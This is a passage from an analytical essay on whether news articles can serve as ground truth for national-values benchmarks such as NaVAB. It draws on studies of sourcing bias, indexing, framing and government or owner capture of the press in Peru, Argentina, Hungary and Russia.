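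The choice of speaker can change which opinion gets into print. In *Newsweek*'s stories about the Vietnam War in 1967, generals supplied 17% of the quotes, other officers 33%, and civilian officials and government spokesmen 24%. Enlisted men, who vastly outnumbered the generals, supplied 13%. According to Gans, reporters had difficulty interviewing enlisted men, who were generally less optimistic about the war than their officers. Statements about the war extracted from these quotes would have been more hopeful than the average soldier's views.

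Large institutions also spend heavily to make themselves easy for journalists to cover. The University of Oregon's *Introduction to US Politics* reproduces a list of the US Air Force's public relations work from a 1988 book by Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky. The list includes 3,200 news conferences, 11,000 speeches and 500 flights for journalists. Gans points out that the movement against the Vietnam War could not afford to rebut more than a fraction of the Pentagon's claims, even when it had convincing evidence.

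Powerful people mostly get into the news by doing things that journalists already consider newsworthy, so officials don't need to bully anyone into covering them. Gans found that top editors and producers had little contact with powerful sources and could turn down their story ideas.

### Primary definers

Officials also tend to speak first, which matters according to *Policing the Crisis* (Hall and colleagues, 1978), a study of the British panic about mugging in 1972 and 1973. The book argues that impartiality rules add to the effect of deadlines, because reporters who must keep their own opinions out of a story look for statements from accredited sources, such as members of parliament, employers, union leaders and experts. A rule against reporters' own bias therefore gives people in established institutions a regular advantage.

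Hall and colleagues call such people primary definers, because they establish what an issue is about. Opponents get a chance to reply, but they have to answer the question as the primary definers framed it. Once the British press treated race relations as a problem of numbers, even liberals who showed that the immigration figures were exaggerated had accepted that the debate was about numbers.

Balancing the answers in a benchmark would not solve this problem. If a builder collected statements from both sides of that debate and kept them all, every item would still be about how many immigrants Britain had. The questions would leave out the concerns of citizens who cared more about discrimination by employers.

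Newspapers can also make an official's view look like the public's. Hall and colleagues describe a 1973 report in which the Chief Inspector of Constabulary claimed that rising violent crime had aroused justifiable public concern. The *Daily Mirror* turned this into a headline about "Aggro Britain" and the mindless violence of bully boys. Editorials sometimes go further and claim to speak for the public, writing "the public believes" instead of "we believe". A program that extracts such a sentence would record an editor's guess about public opinion as public opinion itself.

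Hall and colleagues do not think that officials always get to define an issue. Trade unions could offer a rival account of a strike because they had members, a clear position and a recognised role in negotiations. Unions were still more likely to be heard if they made a "reasonable" case, and groups with less access risked being dismissed as extremists. But the theory is easier to illustrate than to test, since a researcher can usually find some official who defined an issue early and call that person the primary definer.

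### Counting the speakers

Political scientists have been counting news sources since Leon Sigal's work in the early 1970s, and most of the counts show journalists relying on a narrow range of government sources. In a study of American front pages that the University of Oregon course summarises, 55% of sources were governmental. Staff stories in local papers used fewer federal officials than those in the *Times* and *Post* (16% of sources against 32%) but more state and local officials (32% against 11%). Government sources made up 48% of the total in the local papers and 54% in the national ones. Adding regional newspapers to a benchmark might therefore shift the balance between levels of government more than it would increase the share of citizens among the sources.

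The Global Media Monitoring Project, whose volunteers code one day's news every five years, provides a much larger and more recent count. *Who Makes the News?* (Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina, 2025) covers 30,049 news items from 94 countries on 6 May 2025, featuring 58,563 people. Women make up 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in newspapers, television and radio, and 29% of those on news websites. Women's share in these traditional media has risen by only nine percentage points since 1995. Ethnic, religious and other minorities make up 5% of people in traditional news and 9% online.

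Politician was the most common occupation for both women and men in the news, followed by government employee. Politics and government was the largest topic of the day, and women were only 22% of the people in traditional political news and 9% of those in stories about national defence.

About half the sample in any decent opinion survey would be women. The shortage of women quoted in the news matters more for a value benchmark when women and men disagree on the question. Quoting mostly men does little harm if women and men in a country hold similar views on taxation, but statements taken from defence news would be badly skewed if they differ on military spending.

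The monitors also code each person's role in a story. Online, women are 40% of the people who represent popular opinion, for example in street interviews, and 39% of those who describe a personal experience. Their share is lowest among experts and spokespersons. Macharia and colleagues conclude that news outlets have learnt to include women's voices without giving them authority.

These figures give women's share within each role, so they don't show that 40% of speakers are ordinary citizens. A role could be 40% women even if hardly anyone appeared in it. To know how often citizens speak, a benchmark builder would need each role's share of all speakers. Even that share wouldn't show how often citizens express values, since a witness to a flood or a patient describing a hospital may express none.

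The count is also limited because it covers only one day, the day before cardinals were to begin choosing a new pope. The timing increased the amount of religious news, but it is unlikely to explain the shortage of women, which seven rounds of monitoring have found.

### Indexing

Politicians often disagree, as German ones do over abortion, which gives the news several official views to report. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Lance Bennett proposes that journalists at leading news organisations "index" the range of views in their news and editorials to the range in mainstream government debate. Critics outside government get space while powerful officials also oppose a policy, but they mostly disappear from the news once those officials give up, however many citizens agree with them. Those who still get in often do so through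 protests or law-breaking, which makes them look less credible.

Bennett tested the idea on the *New York Times*'s coverage of American funding for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. For about three years, a majority in the House of Representatives resisted President Reagan's requests for military aid. In the spring of 1986, the White House ran a campaign accusing vulnerable members of being soft on communism, and in June the House voted for the aid.

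Two coders read the newspaper's index summaries of 2,148 articles and editorials from January 1983 to October 1986 and recorded who expressed an opinion on the policy and which side they took. Of the 889 opinions in news articles, 604 (68%) came from American government officials or bodies. Only 139 (16%) came from Americans outside government, and many of those were candidates in the 1984 presidential primaries. There were 30 references to opinion polls, five of them in headlines.

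During the White House campaign, opposition from Congress fell from 19% of all opinion in the news to 5%. Opposition on the opinion pages dropped to the bottom of its previous range, although several regular columnists kept objecting. Bennett divided the whole period into 17 intervals and found a correlation of 0.63 between congressional opposition and the balance of opinion on those pages. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two moved in perfect step, and 0 that they were unrelated.)

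Public opinion did not shift with Congress. Opposition to the policy averaged almost 60% in Harris polls, and Bennett describes it as remarkably stable. A pipeline that extracted value statements from the *Times* in the summer of 1986 would probably have found much less opposition than one run a year earlier. Its builder might have concluded that American values had changed, when the main change was in Congress.

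Bennett's study is good evidence that news coverage can diverge from public opinion in a country with a free press. It is weaker evidence for indexing as a general rule, because it covers one newspaper and one issue. Both measures in the correlation also come from that newspaper, since Bennett measured congressional opposition by what the *Times* reported and not by congressional records. If the editors had lost interest in the story for reasons of their own, both measures could have fallen together.

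Later work found that journalists are more independent. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a study of coverage of an American crisis with Libya, reports that journalists seemed to look to foreign sources for opinions against the dominant policy. They also overemphasised some American elites and marginalised others, which they would not have done if they had simply copied the balance of official opinion. This could reflect independent judgement or the unequal power of the sources.

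The verdict also depends on what indexing means. On a proportional reading, if 30% of officials oppose a policy, about 30% of the opinions in the news should too. On a parametric reading, officials set only the outer limits of debate, and journalists can divide the space within those limits as they like. A newspaper that gave half its space to that 30% would contradict the proportional reading but fit the parametric one. The difference matters to a benchmark builder because news would be a fair sample of official opinion under the proportional reading, but not a fair sample of anyone's opinion under the parametric one.

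It is disputed why coverage of the Vietnam War became more critical after the Tet Offensive of 1968. Bennett attributes the change to the growing number of liberals attacking the war. But reporters concluded very quickly that the communist attacks showed American policy was failing, at a time when one would expect them to support their government, so events can sometimes change the news before politicians do.

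### One protest, two value statements

Two newspapers can quote the same people and still give readers opposite ideas of what happened by framing the story differently. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient to promote a particular interpretation. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though it need not do all four.

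During the Cold War, for example, American news often presented a foreign civil war as a problem caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and proposed American support for their opponents as the remedy. Every fact in such a report could be accurate. Entman argues that what a report omits matters as much as what it includes, because readers are unlikely to think of a cause or remedy that the text leaves out.

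Suppose a thousand people march through a city after a man dies in police custody. Some throw bottles, and the police arrest forty. The teaching page *Framing Theory* suggests two ways to define the problem at a protest like this: the police are using excessive force against detainees, or people are vilifying the police. Two reporters at the same march might develop these into the following frames.

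| Part of the frame | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Police used excessive force on people they had detained | Marchers and politicians are vilifying the police |
| Cause | A police culture that tolerates violence | Public figures who blame officers before the facts are known |
| Judgement | The officers abused their power | The officers showed restraint under attack |
| Remedy | Parliament should reduce police powers at protests | Parliament should increase police powers at protests |

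A pipeline like NaVAB's takes a sentence from each report. If it picks the sentences that propose remedies, report A yields "Parliament should reduce police powers at protests" and report B yields the opposite. The ground truth then depends on which newspaper the builder collected. If the builder collected both, a procedure like Conflict Reduction would keep the position that appeared in more articles.

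The result also depends on which sentence the program picks. A sentence that names a problem or a cause reads like a fact, so a statement such as "police used excessive force" tests whether a model believes a disputed report. Only sentences that give a judgement or a remedy express a value directly. Whichever sentence it picks, the program drops the surrounding facts, so readers lose the chance to notice that the reporter could have told the story differently.

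Both reports could represent views held by most of the public. Entman cites survey research on AIDS by Sniderman, Brody and Tetlock, in which a majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, but a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Many people evidently cared about both, and the wording determined which concern they applied. Citizens could similarly want the police to use less force and the marchers to stop throwing bottles, but a benchmark builder could not learn that from either of the extracted statements.

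### Do the people quoted agree with the outlets?

NaVAB's quoted statements come from people rather than outlets. Because models score about as well on them as on the official statements, Ju and colleagues suggest that the values individuals express are "largely aligned with the official media values within the same country". If this were right, it would matter much less whether a benchmark drew on news or on citizens.

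One problem is that the outlets chose whom to quote. If a newspaper opposes abortion reform and mostly interviews other opponents, its quotes will match its editorials whatever its readers think. The items that Ju and colleagues print feature the kinds of speakers Gans would predict, including a congresswoman, a Conservative MP and a Chinese vice premier. In one item that mentions ordinary people, the speaker is a professor who says elites should learn to empathise with them. The clearest example of a private citizen is a man who believes that staff at a British supermarket suspected him of stealing because of his race. He is describing his experience, which does not tell us which policies he supports.

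Ju and colleagues also noticed that their American and British sets share some news content, including paraphrased views from the same people or organisations. People whose opinions appear in two countries' news are unlikely to be typical citizens of either.

Similar scores on the two sets of value statements would not show that the sets agree, even if the outlets had quoted a random sample of the population. A model can do equally well on two sets that have no questions in common, just as a student can get 90% in both chemistry and history. Similar scores are to be expected anyway, because both sets come from the same articles and GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for both.

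The published scores show that such a match means little. On the multiple-choice method, leaving out the two base models, scores on China's quoted statements differ from scores on China's official statements by an average of 1.0 percentage point, and from scores on the American official statements by the same average. By Ju and colleagues' reasoning, this would mean that the people quoted in Chinese state media share the values of CNN and the *New York Times* as fully as those of *People's Daily*.

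Germany's two sets differ by about 3 points, more likely because of the age of its source newspapers than because individuals there disagree with their media more than individuals elsewhere do, as the same reasoning would imply.

To test the claim properly, a builder could find quoted and official statements that answer the same question and count how often they agree. Software could do most of this, since the pipeline already writes a question for every statement. The builder should also record each speaker's role, so that agreement between a newspaper and a minister is not mistaken for agreement between a newspaper and the public.

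But a benchmark builder could find close agreement between a newspaper's news and opinion pages when neither represents the majority of citizens. In Bennett's study, the officials reported on the news pages and the writers on the opinion pages both turned away from opposing a policy that most of the public still opposed.

### Could the news track citizens' values anyway?

News that quotes officials could still reflect the public's views indirectly, because officials in a democracy represent voters. Bennett thinks it is generally reasonable to give elected officials a privileged voice, unless they exclude a stable majority or seem to be acting improperly. On some issues, competition between politicians and their fear of losing elections could push them to express most of what voters think.

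Competition for audiences might have a similar effect. A textbook chapter, *Media and Crime*, describes a market model in which media businesses publish whatever will attract the largest audience and so maximise advertising revenue. Gans documents this pressure in the 1960s, when one network asked two presidents of its news division to resign because they could not overcome NBC's lead in the ratings. An outlet that constantly offended its audience's values would probably lose customers.

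However, what people want to read about can be very different from what they approve of. A newspaper may sell more copies by reporting murders even though its readers don't approve of murder. An outlet also only has to please its own audience, which may be younger, richer or more left-wing than the country as a whole.

In Gans's account, journalists often treated their relatives, friends and neighbours as representative of the audience. If these people were excited about a new trend, journalists took it as a sign that others would be interested. One senior editor came to view the anti-war movement more favourably after police beat demonstrators at the 1968 Democratic convention, because those demonstrators "were our children". In this case, the opinion outside government that influenced the news was that of families like the editor's.

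News could also shape people's values, as Ju and colleagues argue when they defend official news as a source. If the news persuades people, their values will come to match it. Entman describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that shows how much presentation can matter. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would "save 200" for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result, but only 22% did when told that "400 will die" under the same programme.

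These participants chose between unfamiliar programmes for fighting an imaginary disease, so they had no earlier opinion to defend. People who have thought about an issue for years are probably harder to move. Entman warns that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience. Reagan campaigned for the contras for three years with constant access to the news, yet polls still showed majority opposition. Even when persuasion works, it takes time, so this year's text might be a better guide to later opinion than to current opinion.

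The monitoring project offers a rough measure of how closely news follows society on one subject. Macharia and colleagues estimate from statistical comparisons that reality leaves 65% to 75% of the gender inequality in the news unexplained. It might explain the rest, so the news is not detached from the society around it. But the estimate concerns how the news represents women and men, and a country's news could misrepresent them while reporting the country's moral disagreements well, or the reverse.

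How well the news represents citizens probably varies widely by topic. Bennett expected the American press to represent popular views fairly well on abortion, where elites disagree openly, and much worse on foreign policy and national security. But even abortion coverage can't be assumed to represent citizens everywhere, since most conservative voters in Germany reject the abortion law that their leaders defend. A benchmark builder therefore cannot measure the gap between news and public opinion on a few issues and apply the same correction to the rest.

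## How do governments and owners control what the press prints?

Journalists who rely on officials for their stories can still quote critics, but they may be unable to if their newspaper's owner needs money or licences from the government. Media capture is control of nominally independent media by governments or private interests through ownership, money, regulation or threats. It can happen even where the constitution guarantees a free press. Russia's 1993 constitution prohibits censorship, yet Besley and Prat (2006) observed in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* that state-controlled companies owned all of the country's national broadcasters. A benchmark built from private newspapers may therefore reflect the government's opinions, even in a country with no official censor.

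### Channels of control

Ownership is the most direct means of control. The government sets the editorial line of a state-controlled outlet, so it doesn't need to bargain over each story. Private owners are often vulnerable to government pressure through their other businesses. Until 2003, the carmaker FIAT's group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports, subsidies for car buyers and new roads. According to Besley and Prat, both papers had a reputation for being friendly to the government, or at least not hostile, whichever party was in power.

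Advertising gives governments influence over outlets they don't own. In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) cite a report by two campaign groups that found government agencies supplied about 75% of the media's advertising income in the Argentine province of Tierra del Fuego. In December 2002, the newspaper *Río Negro* covered a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén province, and the province withdrew nearly all its advertising that month. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that this violated the newspaper's right to free speech.

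Governments can use regulation to reward or punish the press. After Argentina devalued its currency in 2002, the Clarín media group defaulted on its dollar debts and its creditors threatened to take it over. Congress then capped foreign stakes in "cultural goods" at 30%, and the government extended the group's cable licences by ten years. In 2009, the day after the newspaper *Clarín* reported a corruption scandal at the tax authority, more than 200 tax inspectors arrived. In Hungary, *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market* describes how the government captured regulators and public broadcasters and used state money to change who owns the private media.

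A government can also reward friendly outlets with interviews, which take almost no money or effort to give. Bribery and laws against certain views are the crudest methods of control, but they have left some of the best evidence.

### The price of silence

Besley and Prat's model shows when a government can afford to silence the press. A politician in office is either good or bad. If the politician is bad, there is some chance that the news outlets obtain proof. They cannot invent news, so each one either prints the proof or suppresses it. Before they publish, the politician privately offers each outlet a payment for its silence. Voters then re-elect the politician unless at least one outlet has printed the proof. Four quantities determine the result:

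- n is the number of independent outlets.
- a is what an outlet earns from its audience if it alone prints the story. If m outlets print it, each earns a/m.
- r is what re-election is worth to the politician.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is what the politician must spend to give an outlet one euro's worth of benefit. It is high if laws and courts make such payments difficult.

The politician captures the press if n × τ × a ≤ r, or equivalently if n ≤ r/(τa).

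Suppose there are six newspapers, an exclusive is worth €10 million, re-election is worth €100 million to the politician and τ is 2. A newspaper would earn only about €1.7 million from the story if all six printed it, but €10 million if the other five took the politician's money and it alone printed. Each newspaper will therefore refuse anything less than €10 million, which costs the politician €20 million. Silencing all six would cost €120 million, which is more than re-election is worth, so the politician gives up and voters learn the truth. If there were only three newspapers, silencing them would cost €60 million, and the politician would pay.

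A government can still control many newspapers if it can pay them easily. If τ fell to 1.2, paying all six would cost €72 million, and the politician would do it. Besley and Prat expect τ to be lowest for state-owned media, unless an arrangement like the BBC's protects their independence, and highest for private companies with many shareholders. The number n counts independent decision-makers, so six newspapers with the same owner count as one. A benchmark builder who collects from six titles should check who owns them before treating them as six sources.

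Data from 88 countries fit Besley and Prat's model. In countries where the state held at least 30% of the market among the five largest newspapers, the president or prime minister had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. But leaders who stay in power longer also have more time to acquire newspapers, and Besley and Prat do not treat the comparison as proof that state ownership keeps leaders in office.

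In an extended version of the model, politicians steal less when the press is more likely to catch them. A country's newspapers could therefore contain no scandals either because a very independent press deters theft or because a very obedient one doesn't report it. A program that extracts statements from the news would find no criticism in either case.

The model fits what happened in Peru in the 1990s, where the secret-police chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept receipts for his bribes and filmed himself paying them. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare his bribes between 1998 and 2000. He paid politicians less than $300,000 a month and judges about $250,000, though the figure for judges is partly a guess. He paid television channels more than $3 million a month.

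Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress, so he bought 17 of the 69 opposition members and could replace anyone who asked for too much. But any widely watched channel could expose him on its own, so he had to buy all of them. McMillan and Zoido add that television mattered more to him because it could turn the whole public against the government at once. Channel owners were also richer than judges and politicians, though some were deeply in debt, which may have made them cheaper to bribe.

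Montesinos paid Channel 2 $500,000 a month under a contract that let him review each day's news before broadcast and barred the channel from showing anything about candidates or political issues without his written approval. He had first taken over the channel by coercion. When its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, began broadcasting investigations of the secret police in 1997, the government revoked his Peruvian citizenship. Foreigners could not own television channels, so a compliant judge gave control to the minority shareholders. The takeover led to demonstrations in Lima and criticism from abroad.

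Montesinos also bought content, which the model does not allow for. He paid the tabloid *El Tío* by the item: $500 for a short article, $5,000 for a full-page one, and $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline. Several other tabloids reportedly had similar deals. A pipeline like NaVAB's would probably have recorded such headlines as the newspapers' own positions. Because several papers printed the same line, they would also have looked like independent sources that agreed.

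### When the advertising moves, the news changes

Bribes are rarely documented, so most researchers look for a link between legal payments and content. Di Tella and Franceschelli studied Argentina's four main newspapers from April 1998 to December 2007. An assistant measured how much of each front page covered corruption in the current national government, and the researchers compared the monthly totals with what the government spent on advertising in each paper.

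Newspapers covered less corruption in months when they received more advertising. An increase of 260,000 pesos (one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation) was associated with about a quarter of a front page less corruption coverage per month. This estimate adjusts for differences between newspapers, between months and in each newspaper's relationship with each president. Without that last adjustment, the link is more than twice as strong, so much of that stronger link probably reflects political sympathy rather than payment.

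Even the adjusted figure is only a correlation. Officials may dislike placing advertisements next to stories about corruption, or a scandal may sell so many copies that private advertisers take the space. But the link disappeared for scandals that did not involve the government, as one would expect if the government was using the money to buy protection.

Hungary provides better evidence because outlets suddenly changed hands, or their owners changed sides. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) compares advertising by state-owned firms, such as the national lottery, with advertising by private firms. Under right-wing governments, the share of state firms' advertising in the two leading political dailies that went to the right-wing one, *Magyar Nemzet*, rose by 37 percentage points. Its owner, Lajos Simicska, was a former roommate of the prime minister, Viktor Orbán.

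Szeidl and Szucs tested whether state firms simply wanted to reach conservative readers by looking at *Metropol*, a free newspaper that commuters picked up in underground stations. Simicska's business partner bought it in 2011. Within a month, its share of state firms' newspaper advertising rose from 20% to 50%, while its share of private firms' newspaper advertising stayed low. The commuters could hardly have changed so quickly. Mérték Media Monitor's *Censorship without censors* (2014) reports a similar rise over a longer period, from 12.8% of state advertising in daily newspapers in 2008, when *Metropol* had a Swedish owner, to 49% in 2012.

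In February 2015 Simicska and Orbán fell out publicly. The share of state firms' newspaper advertising that went to Simicska's two dailies fell from 60% to 20%. The share of *Magyar Nemzet*'s articles that mentioned a government corruption scandal rose by 1.25 percentage points relative to a right-wing daily that Simicska did not own. Before the quarrel, the main left-wing daily's share had been only 1.1 points higher than *Magyar Nemzet*'s, and afterwards that gap almost closed.

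By contrast, after a firm with ties to the central bank governor's family bought the news portal Origo in 2016, state firms shifted their online advertising towards it. Its corruption coverage fell by 1.65 points relative to its main competitor, Index.

The *Magyar Nemzet* case is a little less clear than Origo's, because several of its leading journalists resigned during the quarrel and some of Orbán's supporters may have stopped reading it. Together, the two cases are still strong evidence that a newspaper's content can change a lot without citizens changing their views. A benchmark builder who collected *Magyar Nemzet* articles in 2014 and again in 2016 could easily have mistaken a quarrel between two men for a change in Hungarian attitudes to the government.

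The owners may simply have printed what they believed. The later published version, *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021), uses a statistical model to separate owners' ideology from the exchange of favours, and concludes that both matter. The two are also linked, because targeted advertising makes newspapers more profitable for investors who already support the government. Over time such investors may own more of the press, and they will not need instructions to print favourable coverage.

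More recent work suggests that this pattern lasted. MJRC's *New Report Reveals Political Influence Skewing Financial Outcomes in Hungarian Media* (2025) covers 20 Hungarian media companies. Those with ties to Fidesz, Orbán's party, received a disproportionate share of state advertising, often regardless of audience size. The study compares companies' finances and does not measure what they printed, so it is stronger evidence that the means of capture were still in place than of their effect.

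Almost all of these measurements concern corruption, and a report that a minister took a bribe is not a statement of values. They don't show that advertising changes news about marriage or religion by the same amount. *El framing de la economia en la prensa local de Argentina* (2022) is more relevant to benchmarks because it examines the framing of headlines in 22 Argentine newspapers during the 2017 election campaign. Newspapers with national government advertising were more likely to present national economic news positively, especially where the local government belonged to the president's party. A value statement from such a newspaper could approve of the government's economic policy even if most of its readers did not.

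A ruling party that owns a newspaper needs none of these exchanges to control it. Szeidl and Szucs consider the evidence of capture most convincing in autocracies, and cite a study of China by Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu alongside the one on Peru. *People's Daily*, one of NaVAB's main Chinese sources, belongs to the Communist Party and does not claim to be independent of it. China also has commercial newspapers that need readers and private advertisers. By Besley and Prat's reasoning, those newspapers should lose more by suppressing a popular story, so their content might be closer to what readers want. NaVAB's Chinese sources include none of them, so the benchmark cannot show whether the two kinds of newspaper differ.

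### Views that the law forbids

Governments can silence critics by imprisoning them, without paying newspapers to ignore them. The Latvian company Tilde had to decide how to handle text from Russia, where this happens, when it built TildeOpen, a language model for 34 European languages. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) explain that most Russian-language web text comes from Russia. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has been a crime there, with sentences of up to 15 years. Russia has also widened its ban on "LGBT propaganda". As a result, Russian text on these subjects mostly expresses one viewpoint, which comes "not from organic societal consensus but from legal suppression of the alternatives".

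The developers first removed websites on lists of banned or unreliable sources, including Russian state media under European Union sanctions, but still found a lot of pro-war and anti-Ukrainian material. A program then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they used, and the developers deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

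Their reasoning about the law seems right, and it applies to benchmarks as much as to training data. If a thousand Russian articles support the war and none oppose it, the articles are good evidence of the official position but very weak evidence of what Russians think, because the count would be much the same whether 30% or 90% of Russians supported the war. The ban also doesn't show that most Russians secretly oppose the war.

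The filter is harder to assess. It removes documents by subject, not opinion, so it presumably also deleted Russians' criticism of the war and ordinary discussions of history. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuances from places such as forums. They did not train a second model without the filter for comparison, because of the cost, and they have not tested the finished model for political bias.

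They also contrast Russian with the other languages in their data, which they say come from places where people can and do express a variety of views on these subjects. That may be too generous. Their data include 33.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Hungarian, and the Hungarian studies show how far money can shift the balance of coverage without any ban. Hungary still differs from Russia in an important way, because a Hungarian newspaper could legally print the criticism that *Magyar Nemzet* left out.

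Deleting one-sided text may suit a developer who only wants to stop a model from repeating it, but it does not give a benchmark builder the missing opinions. If a builder has only Russian domestic text, calling the answers drawn from it Russian values would count the silence of people who fear prison as agreement. The builder could instead label those answers as the official position, or leave out the questions on which the law forbids disagreement.

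### Why more articles do not help

NaVAB started with about 6.1 million articles, but a collection that large can still be biased. Combining many newspapers averages out their biases if each errs in its own direction, but capture pushes many outlets in the same direction, so adding more of them mostly repeats the error.

Suppose citizens are evenly divided over a government policy, but a supporter's opinion is four times as likely to get into print as an opponent's. About 80% of printed opinions will then support the policy. A random sample of 100 printed opinions would put support at 80%, give or take 8 percentage points. A sample of 10,000 would measure printed opinion more precisely, to within 0.8 points, but its estimate would still be about 30 points above support among citizens.

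More generally, if a share p of citizens hold the official view and their opinions are s times as likely to appear in print, the printed share is

sp / (sp + 1 − p).

A builder who knew s could calculate p from the printed share, but nobody can learn s from the articles alone. If s were 16 instead of 4, a printed share of 80% would mean that only 20% of citizens held the official view. A fully effective ban keeps all opponents out of print, so the printed share is 100% for any p above zero, and the builder cannot calculate p.

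This calculation assumes that newspapers cover the policy. If they avoid a subject, the pipeline extracts no statements about it and the benchmark has no question about it. Even without a ban, the choice of outlets can determine whether a subject is included. Di Tella and Franceschelli counted 101 corruption scandals in the four Argentine newspapers, and more than half appeared on the front page of only one paper.

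A captured press also looks more united than a free one. Procedures such as Conflict Reduction, which deletes statements that contradict an outlet's dominant stance, have little to delete when owners or officials have already removed dissent. A benchmark builder who expects a nation's values to be coherent could mistake the most controlled press for the best source. In the example above, the procedure would tend to delete the 20% of opinions that opposed the policy, and the answer key would look the same as one from a country that had banned those opinions.

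### Where citizens still get into print

Governments often control only part of the press. Montesinos did not bribe some Peruvian outlets, including the newspapers *El Comercio* and *La República* and a small cable station, Channel N. In one recording he dismisses *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies. Its owners may also have valued their reputation too highly to take a bribe. In September 2000 Channel N repeatedly broadcast a video of Montesinos bribing a congressman. Other channels then broadcast it too, and the government soon collapsed.

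A benchmark builder who used only these independent outlets would have avoided the paid headlines. But the outlets' readers were richer and better educated than most Peruvians, who read the tabloids and watched the bribed channels. The benchmark's answer key would therefore have shifted from the government's views toward those of the educated elite.

Large newspapers may be harder to influence because they have other income. Nieman Lab reports that corruption coverage in Argentina's two biggest papers, *Clarín* and *La Nación*, was less sensitive to government advertising than coverage in the two smaller ones. In some places, researchers have found little evidence of capture. Szeidl and Szucs cite a study of historical American newspapers that found essentially none, and another that found American newspapers' political slant followed their readers' opinions.

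A newspaper that tells readers what they already believe is a poor source of information, but it could be quite a good record of their values. Besley and Prat mention models in which adding independent outlets makes the news more biased, because each outlet caters to a different audience. A benchmark builder who knew the size and make-up of each audience might be able to use the differences between newspapers to find divisions among citizens that a captured press would hide.

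Governments probably also capture coverage of some subjects more than others, because they have the most reason to control news that threatens them. Channel 2's contract with Montesinos covered candidates and political issues but did not mention films or family life. A benchmark builder might trust a captured newspaper more on how to raise children than on how to judge the president. This approach has limits, because the Russian laws make sexuality a political subject too.

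To check whether an outlet's positions belong to its owner or its readers, a builder could compare its position on each subject before and after a recent sale, with a similar outlet as a control, as Szeidl and Szucs did for corruption. If its position on pensions reversed within months while the other outlet's stayed the same, the position was probably the owner's. A position that stayed the same under both owners might be the readers', though two owners can also share an opinion that most of the country rejects.

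## Are the sources chosen for different countries comparable?

NaVAB scores five countries on one scale, so readers will compare the scores. That comparison makes sense only if the text behind each score plays a similar role in its country. Ju and colleagues call all their sources official outlets, but some belong to a government or ruling party, some to private companies and one to Britain's public broadcaster.

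| Source | Owner | Main funding | Who controls the content | Period of the articles | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: foreign ministry website | Chinese government | State budget | The ministry | Not stated | Foreign governments and journalists |
| China: Xuexi Qiangguo | Communist Party | Party and state | The party | Not stated | Party members and officials |
| China: *People's Daily* | Communist Party | Party and state bodies, sales, advertising | The party | Not stated | Officials, party members and the public |
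| China: Hong Kong press releases | Hong Kong government | Hong Kong's budget | The Hong Kong government | Not stated | Local journalists and residents |
| US: CNN | Time Warner, at the time | Advertising and cable fees | Its own editors | 2007–2015 | News audiences in the US and abroad |
| US: *New York Times* | A company under family control | Advertising and readers | Its own editors | 2000–2007 | Readers with more education than most Americans |
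| UK: BBC | Public corporation under a royal charter | Licence fee that households pay | Its own editors, under impartiality rules | 2017 onwards | The British public and readers abroad |
| Germany: historical newspapers | Many different publishers | Mostly sales and advertising | Depends on the paper and the regime | Mostly before the mid-1950s | Readers of the time |
| France: news websites | Not named | Unknown | Unknown | Not stated | Unknown |

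The label "official" clearly fits the foreign ministry and the Hong Kong government, because whatever they publish in their own voice is a government position. The ministry's dataset is named qa_mfa, which suggests that it contains spokespeople's answers to journalists' questions. If so, it probably has a lot about territorial disputes and very little about raising children.

*People's Daily* and Xuexi Qiangguo publish the positions of China's ruling party. Xuexi Qiangguo is a study app whose users earn points for reading articles and passing quizzes. Because the app teaches people these positions, its content is weak evidence of the values they already hold.

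CNN and the *New York Times* have no official standing. The *Times* has an editorial board that publishes opinions in the newspaper's name, but the paper's news reporters work separately from the board, so an "official statement" from a *Times* news story may be a view that nobody at the newspaper has adopted.

The BBC fits the label worst, because its rules forbid its journalists to take sides on controversial public policy and it publishes no editorials. NaVAB nevertheless attributes 2,609 official statements to its British source. If BBC journalists followed their rules, most of these statements must be facts, other people's opinions without the speaker's name, or values so widely shared that nobody considers them controversial. For example, the BBC has no position on abortion that a model's answers could match or contradict.

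For Germany, the meaning of "official" depends on the year. An article from 1910 appeared under the emperor, one from 1925 in a republic whose rival parties had their own newspapers, and one from 1938 under Nazi control.

### Scoring a country's press

Several organisations measure media freedom, and a benchmark builder could use their results to describe the sources. The best-known measure is the World Press Freedom Index, which Reporters Without Borders (RSF) has published since 2002. According to The Communication Initiative, RSF defines press freedom as journalists' ability to select, produce and disseminate news in the public interest without political, economic, legal or social interference.

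RSF sends a questionnaire to journalists, researchers and human rights specialists, and also counts abuses against journalists. It uses the results to score each country from 0 to 100 on five indicators, and the overall score is their average:

score = (political + economic + legal + sociocultural + safety) / 5.

These are the 2026 results for NaVAB's countries. RSF scores Hong Kong separately from mainland China, while NaVAB combines them.

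| Country or territory | Rank out of 180 | Score | RSF's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 14 | 82.17 | Satisfactory |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 79.45 | Satisfactory |
| France | 25 | 76.68 | Satisfactory |
| United States | 64 | 62.61 | Problematic |
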